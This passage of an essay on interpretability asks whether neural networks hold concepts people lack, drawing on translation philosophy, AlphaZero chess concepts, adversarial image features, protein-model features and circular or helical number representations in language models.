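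von Fintel and Matthewson are less confident. They agree that a missing word is not a counterexample, because the speakers may be able to use a longer phrase. For instance, the linguist Daniel Everett reported that Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has no word for "most". But he also recorded a Pirahã sentence that he translated as "We ate most of the fish". Word for word, it describes eating "a bigness of fish" and leaving a smallness. This may well express the same proposition.

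Other cases are more difficult. Burushaski, spoken in Pakistan, has one word for a sibling of the same sex and another for a sibling of the opposite sex. A story in Burushaski can mention the narrator's same-sex sibling throughout and reveal only at the end that both are women. An English translator would have to use "sister", which gives away the sibling's sex, or "sibling", which may make the reader suspicious.

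Keenan's own challenge concerned presuppositions, or what a sentence takes for granted. A Hebrew sentence can identify a woman as, roughly, "the woman that I know the man that gave her the book", which presupposes that a particular man gave her the book. That word order is ungrammatical in English, and a natural paraphrase such as "I know a man who gave some woman a book, and this is that woman" asserts what the Hebrew presupposes. Katz proposed several translations that he thought kept the presuppositions, but von Fintel and Matthewson argue that his translations presuppose the wrong things.

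They conclude that the strongest form of translatability fails. They still find it reasonable to believe that all languages can express the same core content (the conditions under which a statement is true). But they doubt that anyone can make this idea precise enough to be more than a "warm and fuzzy feeling".

This weaker version would be enough for most labels, because readers mainly use a label to know when a feature is active. But all the evidence for it comes from languages that humans developed for human purposes. Katz explained effability as a biological trait of our species, which gives every community "the same stock of possible thoughts". A network doesn't share that biology, and although its training on human writing is a good reason to expect it to have many of the same concepts, the linguistic evidence doesn't rule out others.

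### What people can do without a word

Linguistic relativity is the idea that the language people speak influences how they think or perceive. Experiments on colour, number and smell show that the effect of lacking a word depends on the task, and can be much smaller than the effect of lacking the concept.

Winawer and colleagues (2007) tested whether having two everyday words for blue helps Russian speakers tell shades apart. They showed about 50 Russian and English speakers three squares at a time, in shades from a set of 20 blues. Participants had to pick, as quickly as possible, which of the two lower squares matched the upper one. Russian speakers were faster when the two lower squares fell on different sides of the boundary between the two words than when both fell on the same side. English speakers did not show this advantage.

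The Russian speakers also lost their advantage when they had to rehearse a string of digits silently during the task, but not when they had to remember a visual pattern. This suggests that they were using the words while making the comparison. If Russian had permanently changed how they saw blue, rehearsing digits shouldn't have mattered. English speakers could do the task too, so they could make the distinction without having the pair of words for it.

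Number words make a bigger difference. Gordon (2004) tested seven speakers of Pirahã, which he described as having words for roughly "one", "two" and "many". In the simplest task, he laid out some batteries and asked each participant to lay out the same number. They did well with up to two or three objects but poorly with more, especially in more complicated tasks. Their errors grew in proportion to the quantity, which suggests they were estimating rather than counting. The standard deviation was about 15% of the average answer, so the typical error would be about 0.6 for four objects and 1.5 for ten.

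Frank and colleagues (2008) repeated the tests and interpreted the results differently. As the researchers removed objects from a group of ten, speakers began using the supposed word for "one" when about four were left. The word therefore wasn't a number word, and Pirahã seems to have no word for any exact quantity. Yet participants matched groups of up to ten almost perfectly when they could see the objects and place their own alongside. They made errors when they had to remember the quantity, for example after the experimenter hid the objects.

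The Pirahã speakers in the matching task understood what it was for two groups to match exactly, and Frank and colleagues describe number words as a technology for keeping track of quantities across time and place. But a person can match seven objects by pairing them off one at a time without having any idea of seven, so the task doesn't show that the participants had the concept of each exact number. It also can't show that they were unable to acquire it, because nobody in the experiment tried to teach them. Everett reported that after evening classes he gave in the 1980s, no Pirahã adult could count to ten. The classes come closer to testing whether the Pirahã could acquire the concept, but the students may not have seen much use for counting.

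Smell is the example most like an unfamiliar feature. Western writers have often claimed that smells cannot be put into words. Majid and Burenhult (2014) asked ten speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers on the Malay Peninsula, and ten English speakers to name 12 smells and 80 colours. The Jahai speakers agreed with one another about as well on smells as on colours. The English speakers agreed fairly well on colours but poorly on smells. They described smells at much greater length than colours, and often by guessing the source.

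Jahai has basic words for qualities of smell that many different sources share. One of them covers the smells of petrol, smoke and bat droppings. It translates roughly as "stinging", but an outsider would probably need to smell several examples to use it correctly. An English speaker who saw only the list of sources might conclude that the word was a mixture of unrelated meanings. Jahai speakers learn it as one category and can apply it to new smells, so its members must have something in common. An explainer could similarly mistake a feature for a mixture when it represents a single unfamiliar concept.

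None of these studies found a concept that people could not learn. But all the participants had human senses and brains, and the researchers could only test concepts they understood themselves.

### Davidson against untranslatable schemes

The philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that people cannot make sense of a wholly untranslatable language. He was attacking conceptual relativism, the view that different peoples or periods organise experience with different systems of concepts, so that one group's thoughts may have no counterpart in another's. He noted that its defenders tend to undermine their own examples. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, held that Hopi, a Native American language, couldn't be "calibrated" with English, yet he used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant.

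The argument against complete failure of translation runs roughly as follows:

1. Speakers share a conceptual scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. A wholly different scheme would therefore need a language that nobody could translate into ours.
2. Recognising something as speech means crediting the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions. It is doubtful that we could do this without translating what the speaker says.
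3. An interpreter wouldn't help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian claims to be translating Plutonian, which we can't translate. We would then have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian's claim correctly.
4. Defenders might say that a scheme counts as one because it fits reality or experience. But fitting all the evidence amounts to being true, so an alternative scheme would be a language that is largely true but untranslatable.
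5. Our grasp of truth depends on translation. An English account of truth for German has to tell us that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the last three words translate the German sentence. We therefore have no clear idea of a language that is true but untranslatable.

Partial failure of translation is more relevant to networks, since even Pierucci and colleagues expect many of a model's features to be familiar. Davidson thought that partial failure could not establish a difference in concepts either. Suppose a friend sees a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and calls it a "yawl", a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may use "yawl" to mean what other people call a ketch. We work out what people believe and what they mean at the same time, largely by assuming that most of their beliefs are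 true. On Davidson's view, there is therefore no sharp line between having a different concept and having a different opinion.

Davidson claims that there are no untranslatable languages, and infers from this that there are no alternative conceptual schemes. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that this inference equivocates, and uses Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples to it.

Davidson's argument also depends heavily on recognising speech, whereas researchers can establish that a feature plays a part in a network's computation without translating it. Davidson could reply that playing a part in the computation isn't enough to make something a concept, since a valve affects an engine without representing anything. His argument is therefore compatible with the existence of features that people can't interpret, but it gives reason to doubt that such a feature has a definite meaning.

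### Facts that people could never state

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that reality may include facts beyond human concepts. His best-known example, in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), is the experience of a bat that finds its way by sonar. Nagel thought there is a fact about what that experience is like, but that people may have no way to state it because they can't take up the bat's point of view. He compared such facts to transfinite numbers, which he said would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them.

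Nagel responded to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They have a language and know a good deal about the world, but they can't learn general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If one of them suggested that there were truths none of them could ever understand, the suggestion would be correct. Nagel saw no reason why we couldn't be in the same position relative to a more capable being.

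Davidson's paper gives little reason to reject this case, because he says in passing that he will ignore possible asymmetries in translation, and Nagel's example is one. Adults can translate what the permanent nine-year-olds say, but the nine-year-olds can't translate a physics textbook. Networks and people might be related in a similar way, since a network could learn most human concepts from text and also have some that no human shares. The example shows only that this idea makes sense, and gives no evidence that any network is in the adults' position.

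Hofweber draws the same contrast for facts as for properties. If facts exist independently of language, it is an open question whether human sentences can state all of them. On the view he favours, talk of facts only generalises over what our own sentences can state. "There is a fact that she didn't mention" is then shorthand for a very long list of alternatives: either snow is white and she didn't mention it, or grass is green and she didn't mention it, and so on. The claim that some facts are completely ineffable would therefore be false, because every alternative on the list is stated in our own language.

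But Nagel's nine-year-olds could reason in the same way and conclude that every fact can be stated in their language, and adults would still know about relativity. A defender of Hofweber's view can answer that the nine-year-olds would be right, given what *they* mean by "every fact". That answer makes the conclusion much less reassuring, because a person who worries about unfamiliar machine concepts wants to know whether another system makes useful distinctions that people can't, and a point about how people use the word "fact" doesn't answer that.

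Matti Eklund's *Alien Structure* (2024) concerns the form of a language more than its vocabulary. Eklund considers whether there could be languages that differ radically from ours in how their sentences represent the world, and whether one of them might be better suited to describing reality. Many English sentences pick out a thing and then describe it, as "the cup is red" does. "It is raining" does not, because "it" doesn't refer to anything. A language might, for example, have only sentences like "it is raining" and never refer to individual things. Such a sentence could be true in exactly the same circumstances as an English one and still represent them differently.

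This possibility limits what the weaker version of translatability would achieve. A label might match a feature's activity on every passage and still give the wrong idea of how the network organises the information. For example, the label "violins" is a noun for a kind of object, but nothing in a list of activations has to work like a noun. The difference may not matter for predicting when the feature is active, but it matters more for understanding how the network combines that feature with others.

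### Contents that nobody means

Features differ from all these human and imaginary cases because nobody uses them to mean anything. Searle's principle begins with a speaker who means something, so it doesn't assure us that language can express features. His wider philosophy suggests that a feature has no meaning of its own. As Navarro-Reyes explains, Searle held that only minds are about things in their own right, while marks on paper get their meaning from the people who use them. If features are like marks on paper, they contain no untranslatable thoughts. A label could still be wrong about when a feature is active, but the feature would have no meaning of its own for the label to get wrong.

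In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. For example, "water" refers to H₂O because that is the stuff people have interacted with and talked about, even if they know no chemistry. They argue that existing versions of externalism focus too much on humans, and that philosophers should remove the details specific to humans before applying it to AI. What a program's states are about would then depend on its history, training and purpose as well as its internal workings.

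Suppose two banks end up with identical programs, though one trained its program on records of which customers failed to repay their loans and the other on records of which customers earlier staff had turned away. A feature that is active on the same applications in both programs might represent the risk of default in the first and resemblance to rejected applicants in the second. If externalism is right, nobody could tell which of these the feature represents from its activations alone. A researcher who labels features only from their activity could give both the same label, and at least one label would be wrong.

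In a later chapter, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever define alien content as content that human beings don't or can't express. They find it highly plausible that sophisticated systems such as AlphaGo have some, partly because these systems acquire content very differently from people. A child learns words by dealing with objects and other speakers, while AlphaGo trained largely by playing games against itself. Metasemantics is the study of what gives a state its content, and "alien metasemantics" in the title refers to the possibility that the answer is different for machines than for people.

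Like Pierucci and colleagues' definition of an alien concept, this one covers both content that people could learn to express and content that they never could. An unusual training history makes the first kind likely but isn't enough to show that the second exists. It also isn't obvious that every feature has content in Cappelen and Dever's sense. Their account applies most easily to outputs that people use for some purpose, such as a credit score, and an intermediate feature in a network may have no comparable role.

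Navarro-Reyes notes that Searle's principle looks impossible to refute by example, because anyone who offers a thought as inexpressible seems to have to say which thought it is. Researchers studying a network can avoid this problem by picking out a feature without interpreting it, as Pierucci and colleagues propose.

But researchers can't get corrections from a feature the way linguists can from a Burushaski speaker, who can object that "brother" is the wrong translation and explain why. This makes Davidson's problem about the yawl harder. If a feature labelled "yawls" is active on a picture of a ketch, the label may be slightly wrong, or the network may have mistaken the boat for a yawl. Researchers could move the mast in the picture to see whether the feature responds to the mast's position. If it doesn't, the label needs revising. If it does, the network may well have the ordinary concept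 and sometimes misapply it.

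## Whether trained networks hold concepts that people lack

Philosophical arguments leave open whether any actual network has a concept that people lack. The most promising candidates are networks trained on something other than human writing, since they had less opportunity to pick up human categories. Researchers have studied such networks in chess, image recognition and biology. In these fields they can also check a concept without relying on anyone's description of it. For example, they can test whether a chess plan works against good play or whether a mutated protein still functions.

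### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. It still acquired many familiar ideas. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that it didn't share with people. Their work, which they first released as a preprint in 2023, treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations and searched as follows:

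1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart in strength, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a direction v such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ is the activation in the chosen line and z⁻ the activation in a worse one. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. Of the directions that qualified, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero.
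3. They found other positions that fitted the same direction and tested whether it was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. It trained on some of them and took a test on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They tested for novelty by rebuilding each remaining direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's own games, and then from the same number of patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error however many they used. This removed another 27.1%.

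Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived. The student learned much more from examples of one concept than from random positions out of AlphaZero's games, so the examples had something useful in common. But they also improved its play in random positions, which suggests that some of what it learned was general chess skill.

The novelty test measures what people play, not what they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get a chance to use it, or might avoid it as too risky against a human opponent.

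### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never gave them a label for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
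|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the standard error is calculated across the 13 concepts, eight gains and two losses with this average imply a value of at least 0.3, so the average gain is at most about 2.8 standard errors above zero.

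A bigger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. They divided the puzzles at random, but the second set may still have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. A good control group would have been grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The researchers made that comparison for the student network but not for the people. They present the human study only as a proof of concept.

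The players could put a good deal into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the diagonal, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster explained which of the opponent's moves this prevented and which pawn it protected, but called the follow-up "not natural".

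It was much harder to state what the two plans had in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description would fit a lot of good chess, and they admit that the common element isn't immediately clear. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

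If that improvement was real, the concept fits the third sense of "no human equivalent", in which people can grasp something only after training or new experience. It might also fit the second, in which the concept merely lacks a short description. Researchers could give some players a page of explanation and others only the example positions to decide between the two. Schut and colleagues think a truly new concept may need a new term, though their explanation of the bishop manoeuvre conveys a new idea in familiar words.

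The study could not have found a concept beyond all human understanding, because the teachability test removes any concept that a student can't learn from examples. So the chess results can't be evidence against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand how networks handle new cases.

Go provides further evidence that people can learn from machine play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites 2023 research in which human Go players improved after AlphaGo's unconventional moves led them away from traditional strategies. But players can copy good moves without acquiring the idea behind them, so better play is weaker evidence of a new concept than success on unseen puzzles.

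Language models would be poor judges of whether AlphaZero's concepts can be described. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) asked eight of them to explain why a chess engine preferred one move to another. The models often gave surface observations about the position instead of ideas that also held in continuations they hadn't seen. Models that struggle even in chess, which has a rich human vocabulary, could easily fail to label a concept that a strong player could describe.

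### Patterns in images that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. An altered photograph of a dog may look unchanged to a person, but a network might now classify it as a cat. Tiny changes can do this because their effects add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. If a network multiplies each number by +1 or −1 and adds the results, changing every number by 1 can shift the total by 3,072.

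Many researchers had regarded this as a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks were responding to "non-robust features", which are patterns that help to predict the right answer but that a tiny change can reverse. Their main experiment worked like this:

1. They altered a photograph, say of a dog, until a trained classifier took it for a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
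2. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", and treated the rest of the images in the same way, so that the labels looked wrong to people.
3. They trained a new classifier on these images alone.
4. They tested the new classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

A person who learned from this training set would conclude that dogs are called cats. The new classifier still did well on the ordinary photographs. It must have learned about cats from the invisible alterations, so real pictures of cats must contain similar patterns.

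In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that these patterns are more than quirks of one training set, because they help to classify new, natural images. They would also explain why an image that fools one network often fools others with a different design. But he thinks that a useful pattern may still be an artefact, and that deep learning needs a theory of artefacts. For example, an ambulance's siren seems to drop in pitch as it passes. The drop is a reliable sign that the ambulance has gone by, but it comes from the ambulance's motion relative to the listener, not from a change in the siren itself. Similarly, a pattern that helps a network recognise cats could owe more to how cameras or networks process images than to cats.

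People may also be able to perceive some of these patterns. Buckner describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them.

Other researchers doubt that every adversarial example involves a useful feature. Nakkiran replied to Ilyas and colleagues with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributed them to superposition, the overlap between features that share neurons. On that account, an alteration might activate a network's cat feature through interference, without containing anything specific to cats. Any such explanation must also account for the second classifier's success on ordinary photographs. It is unclear how much current image models still rely on non-robust features, since the 2019 experiment used the classifiers of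 its time.

These patterns are also hard to place among the four senses. Ilyas and colleagues call them incomprehensible to humans, but their experiment trained only networks, so it can't show whether people could learn the patterns with magnified images and plenty of practice. People can understand something without being able to see it. For example, they can't see the ultraviolet markings that guide bees to flowers, but they know about them from special cameras and can describe them in ordinary words.

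### Features that match no entry in a database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in the sequences of real proteins, without any human descriptions of biology. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of a small model called ESM-2, obtaining 10,240 features per layer. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts record what the parts of a protein do.

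To score a match, they combined precision P, the share of a feature's activity that falls where the concept applies, with recall R, the share of the concept's instances that the feature finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

One feature was active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a stretch hundreds of amino acids long. It was active nowhere else, so its precision was 1, but it covered only 1.1% of the domains' amino acids, which would give an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it, which raised the F1 to 1.

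Even with this generous rule and a threshold of only 0.5, fewer than 20% of the features could be labelled with a Swiss-Prot concept. *RumiFold* (2026), a more recent paper on a language model that predicts how proteins fold, found a similar gap using a much longer list of 9,276 concepts, including protein families and types of enzyme. It labelled 13.7% of the model's active features, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary.

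A feature can lack a Swiss-Prot match and still respond to something biologists know, so these figures don't show that more than 80% of the features are unknown to biology. One unmatched feature responded to a hexapeptide beta helix, a coil built from repeats of six amino acids, which biologists had already named but Swiss-Prot had no annotation for. Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe a sample of 1,200 features and then predict from each description how strongly the feature would respond to other proteins. The median correlation with the true responses was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The correlation may be inflated, though, because Claude also saw database information about the test proteins, and the researchers left out features with too few strong examples.

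The share of features with a label depends heavily on the labelling method. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 described all 16,384 features of another protein model, and 16,113 of them fell into eleven familiar categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs. Labelling from a database probably exaggerates how many features are unfamiliar, because a feature is left blank when no entry fits. Labelling with a language model probably hides some unfamiliar features, because the model can nearly always produce a plausible sentence.

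Researchers have matched some apparent errors to real biology. A feature in ESM-2 was strongly active on proteins with a Nudix motif, a short pattern found in certain enzymes. It was also active on one protein that had no Nudix motif recorded in Swiss-Prot, but a second database, InterPro, confirmed that the motif was there. Another feature revealed a missing record of a peptidase domain. A third suggested binding sites in some bacterial enzymes, which Simon and Zou say still need checking. Each feature pointed to an unrecorded instance of a known kind of motif, domain or binding site, which isn't the same as having a new concept.

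Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, come closer to identifying a candidate. Some of their features helped to predict properties of proteins but had no known function, and they hypothesise that these features are involved in mechanisms biologists haven't discovered. If they are right, biologists might be able to put the missing concept into words once they understood the mechanism, as they did with "enzyme" and "gene".

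Work on genomes has concentrated on features that people recognise. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduces Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. The company Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's layers and compared many of the resulting features with established biological concepts. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a website for exploring features of the Evo models, displays the features that correspond to known concepts and ranks them by how accurately they do so. It therefore doesn't show how many features match no known concept.

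Even a recognised feature can be unreliable. One Evo 2 feature is associated with prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, an independent benchmark, found that the feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to DNA unrelated to prophages. As a detector, the feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on the same model.

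### Telling an unknown concept from an artefact

A protein feature that nobody recognises might reflect an undiscovered mechanism. It might also reflect shared ancestry, since related proteins inherit similar sequences whether or not every part affects how the protein works. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mostly store patterns of amino acids that evolved together rather than learning the underlying physics. The feature could also be an artifact of the sparse autoencoder.

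Simon and Zou checked for the last possibility by shuffling the weights inside ESM-2, which destroyed what it had learned, and training new autoencoders on the result. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds each responded to a single type of amino acid. A feature can therefore look meaningful when it reflects only the input data, and an unfamiliar feature is more interesting if nothing like it appears after shuffling.

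Non-robust features also work on new photographs, so a test of a feature should use new data that differ in a way that would break a mere correlation. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examined a network that plays ordinary chess at a rating of 2750, around the level of the world's best players, but is much closer to amateur level at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The pieces still move in the same way, so a general idea about attack or defence should carry over, while a memorised arrangement might not. Schut and colleagues studied a different network, AlphaZero, but they taught and tested their concepts only in standard chess, so some of those concepts could be memorised patterns.

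Experiments on the proteins themselves are more convincing. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* studied mutations that reduce a feature's activity below its level in the normal protein. Proteins lost more function in laboratory measurements when the mutation reduced the feature's activity at more positions. The paper used features that match known annotations, but researchers could apply the same test to features that match none. If reduced activity in one of those features predicted damage across unrelated families of proteins, the feature would probably correspond to a real property of proteins, even if no one could name it.

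But a pattern doesn't have to be real in this sense to count as a machine concept. A non-robust image feature could meet all the criteria that Pierucci and colleagues set for a candidate xeno-representation, because those criteria concern what a model uses, not whether it is right about the world. A biologist looking for new mechanisms can ignore an artefact, but someone trying to predict a classifier's mistakes has to account for it, and may need to learn a concept that has no other use.

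### Whether language models offer a comparable case

The evidence that language models hold concepts people lack is so far weaker than the evidence from chess or proteins, partly because success is harder to recognise. Researchers can check the answer to a chess puzzle against AlphaZero's move and measure what a protein does in a laboratory, but they have no outside standard for most features of a language model. The nearest case is perhaps the invented word that Gemma learned for answers to which another model assigns a higher probability, but researchers haven't tested whether people can learn it.

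Researchers could adapt the grandmaster experiment to test whether people can learn a feature that no explainer can label. They would show people passages on which the feature is active and others on which it isn't, then have them sort new passages without ever giving them a description. The feature's activity would determine the correct answers. A control group would study the same passages with the answers shuffled. If only the first group improved, people would have learned to recognise something that the explainers couldn't put into words. A failure would be harder to interpret, because even the grandmasters made no progress on five of the 13 chess concepts, and people may have needed more examples or time.

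## Describing circles, helices and other continuous shapes

Such a sorting test works for a feature that is either active or inactive on a passage, such as "references to the 1980s". A single label also works for such a feature, because the label describes a condition and the feature's strength shows roughly how well a passage meets it. But networks also represent quantities such as dates, temperatures and positions in a line of text. As one of these varies, the activations often trace out a continuous curved shape, which researchers call a manifold. A single direction can't represent a circle, so a sparse autoencoder has to split the shape among several features. If an explainer then labels each feature separately, no label describes the whole shape.

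### The weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, challenged the assumption that each feature is a single direction. They looked for features that need at least two dimensions, and excluded two kinds that only appear to. The first is a pair of independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude, which could each have its own direction. The second is a set of alternatives that never occur together and each have their own direction, as breeds of dog might.

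Researchers grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by similarity, rebuilt GPT-2's activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In one group's plot, the seven days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. Plots of other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

If Monday is day 0, then day d sits at the point

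(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)),

and each day is about 51.4° further round than the one before. Adding three days means turning by 154.3°, which replaces any point (x, y) with

(−0.90x − 0.43y, 0.43x − 0.90y).

Friday is day 4, at (−0.90, −0.43). The rule moves it to (1, 0), which is Monday. The same rule works for every day, with no special case for the end of the week.

Seven features labelled "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on would leave most of this out. The labels don't show that the days are in order, that Monday is closer to Tuesday (0.87 on this circle) than to Thursday (1.95), or that the same rotation moves any day forward by three. If the seven features were directions at right angles to each other, every pair of days would be 1.41 apart, but the labels would be the same. People may not notice these gaps because they know the calendar and fill in the order themselves, which they couldn't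 do for an unfamiliar quantity.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29, and both did much better on months. The researchers then moved the part of the activation on the circle to another day's point and set the rest to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. So the circle holds most of what these models use to identify the starting day. GPT-2 also has a circle but got only 8 of 49 right, so a circle alone isn't enough to do the sums.

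### Storing a day and calculating with it

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions with ordinary addition rather than by rotating the circle. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February.

To show this, they copied part of the activation from the August question into an unrelated addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months produced February. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of their layer, did the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Deleting them cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%. The circle for the answer became detectable only several layers after the adding. Adding three days corresponds to a rotation on the circle, but Llama does not calculate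 the answer by rotating, so a correct description of a shape can still mislead people about what the network does with it.

Researchers also disagree about whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they mean anything. A time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as a time of day did.

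They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation halfway along the circle from one day to the next. The model's predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) had reported that distances along such a shape match differences in the model's output. But Gupta and colleagues got smooth changes in output only when they intervened near the model's last layers. When they intervened early, the output changed in steps, moving little near each day and rapidly in between. They conclude that Llama has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

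If nothing meaningful lies between Monday and Tuesday, the seven labels don't miss anything there. But they don't convey how definite the text is about the day, which distance from the centre seems to reflect. When a sentence was less definite ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the activation moved inwards, and at an even split it was 21–27% closer to the centre. Weekdays may also be a poor guide to other shapes because they come in seven distinct values. Gupta and colleagues leave colour and other truly continuous quantities to future work.

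### A helix for numbers

Numbers keep growing, so a circle alone can't represent them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models and proposed that each represents a number a with nine terms:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A fitted matrix converts the nine terms into an activation. With only one period T, the result would be a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each full turn adds T to the number. A shape with four periods is harder to picture, but most of the periods have a familiar meaning. For example, the angle for T = 2 shows whether the number is odd or even, and the angle for T = 10 shows its last digit.

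To add two numbers, a network could add their linear terms and their angles. Here is 8 + 7:

| Term | 8 | 7 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8 | 7 | 15 | Size |
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| T = 5 | 216° | 144° | 360°, or 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 288° | 252° | 540°, or 180° | Ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 28.8° | 25.2° | 54° | 15 hundredths of a turn |

The linear term already gives the answer, but the other terms help because activations are noisy and the short periods keep neighbouring numbers apart. On the circle for T = 100, 14 and 15 are only 3.6° apart, while for T = 2 they are on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues deleted just two neurons that dealt with odd and even, Llama's predictions shifted from the right answer towards its neighbours.

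Kantamneni and Tegmark measured how much of GPT-J's behaviour the helix explains. They changed the first number in an addition problem, then replaced that number's activation with the one the formula gives for the original number. This raised the original answer's logit, the score that determines how likely the model is to choose it, by 7.21. Inserting the real activation raised it by 8.34, so the formula recovered 86% of the effect. The increase was 6.13 with a nine-dimensional summary that preserved as much of the variation as possible, and 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. The comparison with the nine-dimensional summary is good evidence that the formula captures what the model uses for addition and isn't just a flexible curve that would fit anything.

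It is not a complete account of how the models represent numbers. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the helix recovered only 5.16 out of 7.86, less than the general summary did. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that it relies on identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Feucht and colleagues later explained part of this step for Llama. Their 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Within a group, each neuron contributes an arrow in the plane of that period's circle, and the arrows add up to one that points at the answer.

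### Counting characters along a curve

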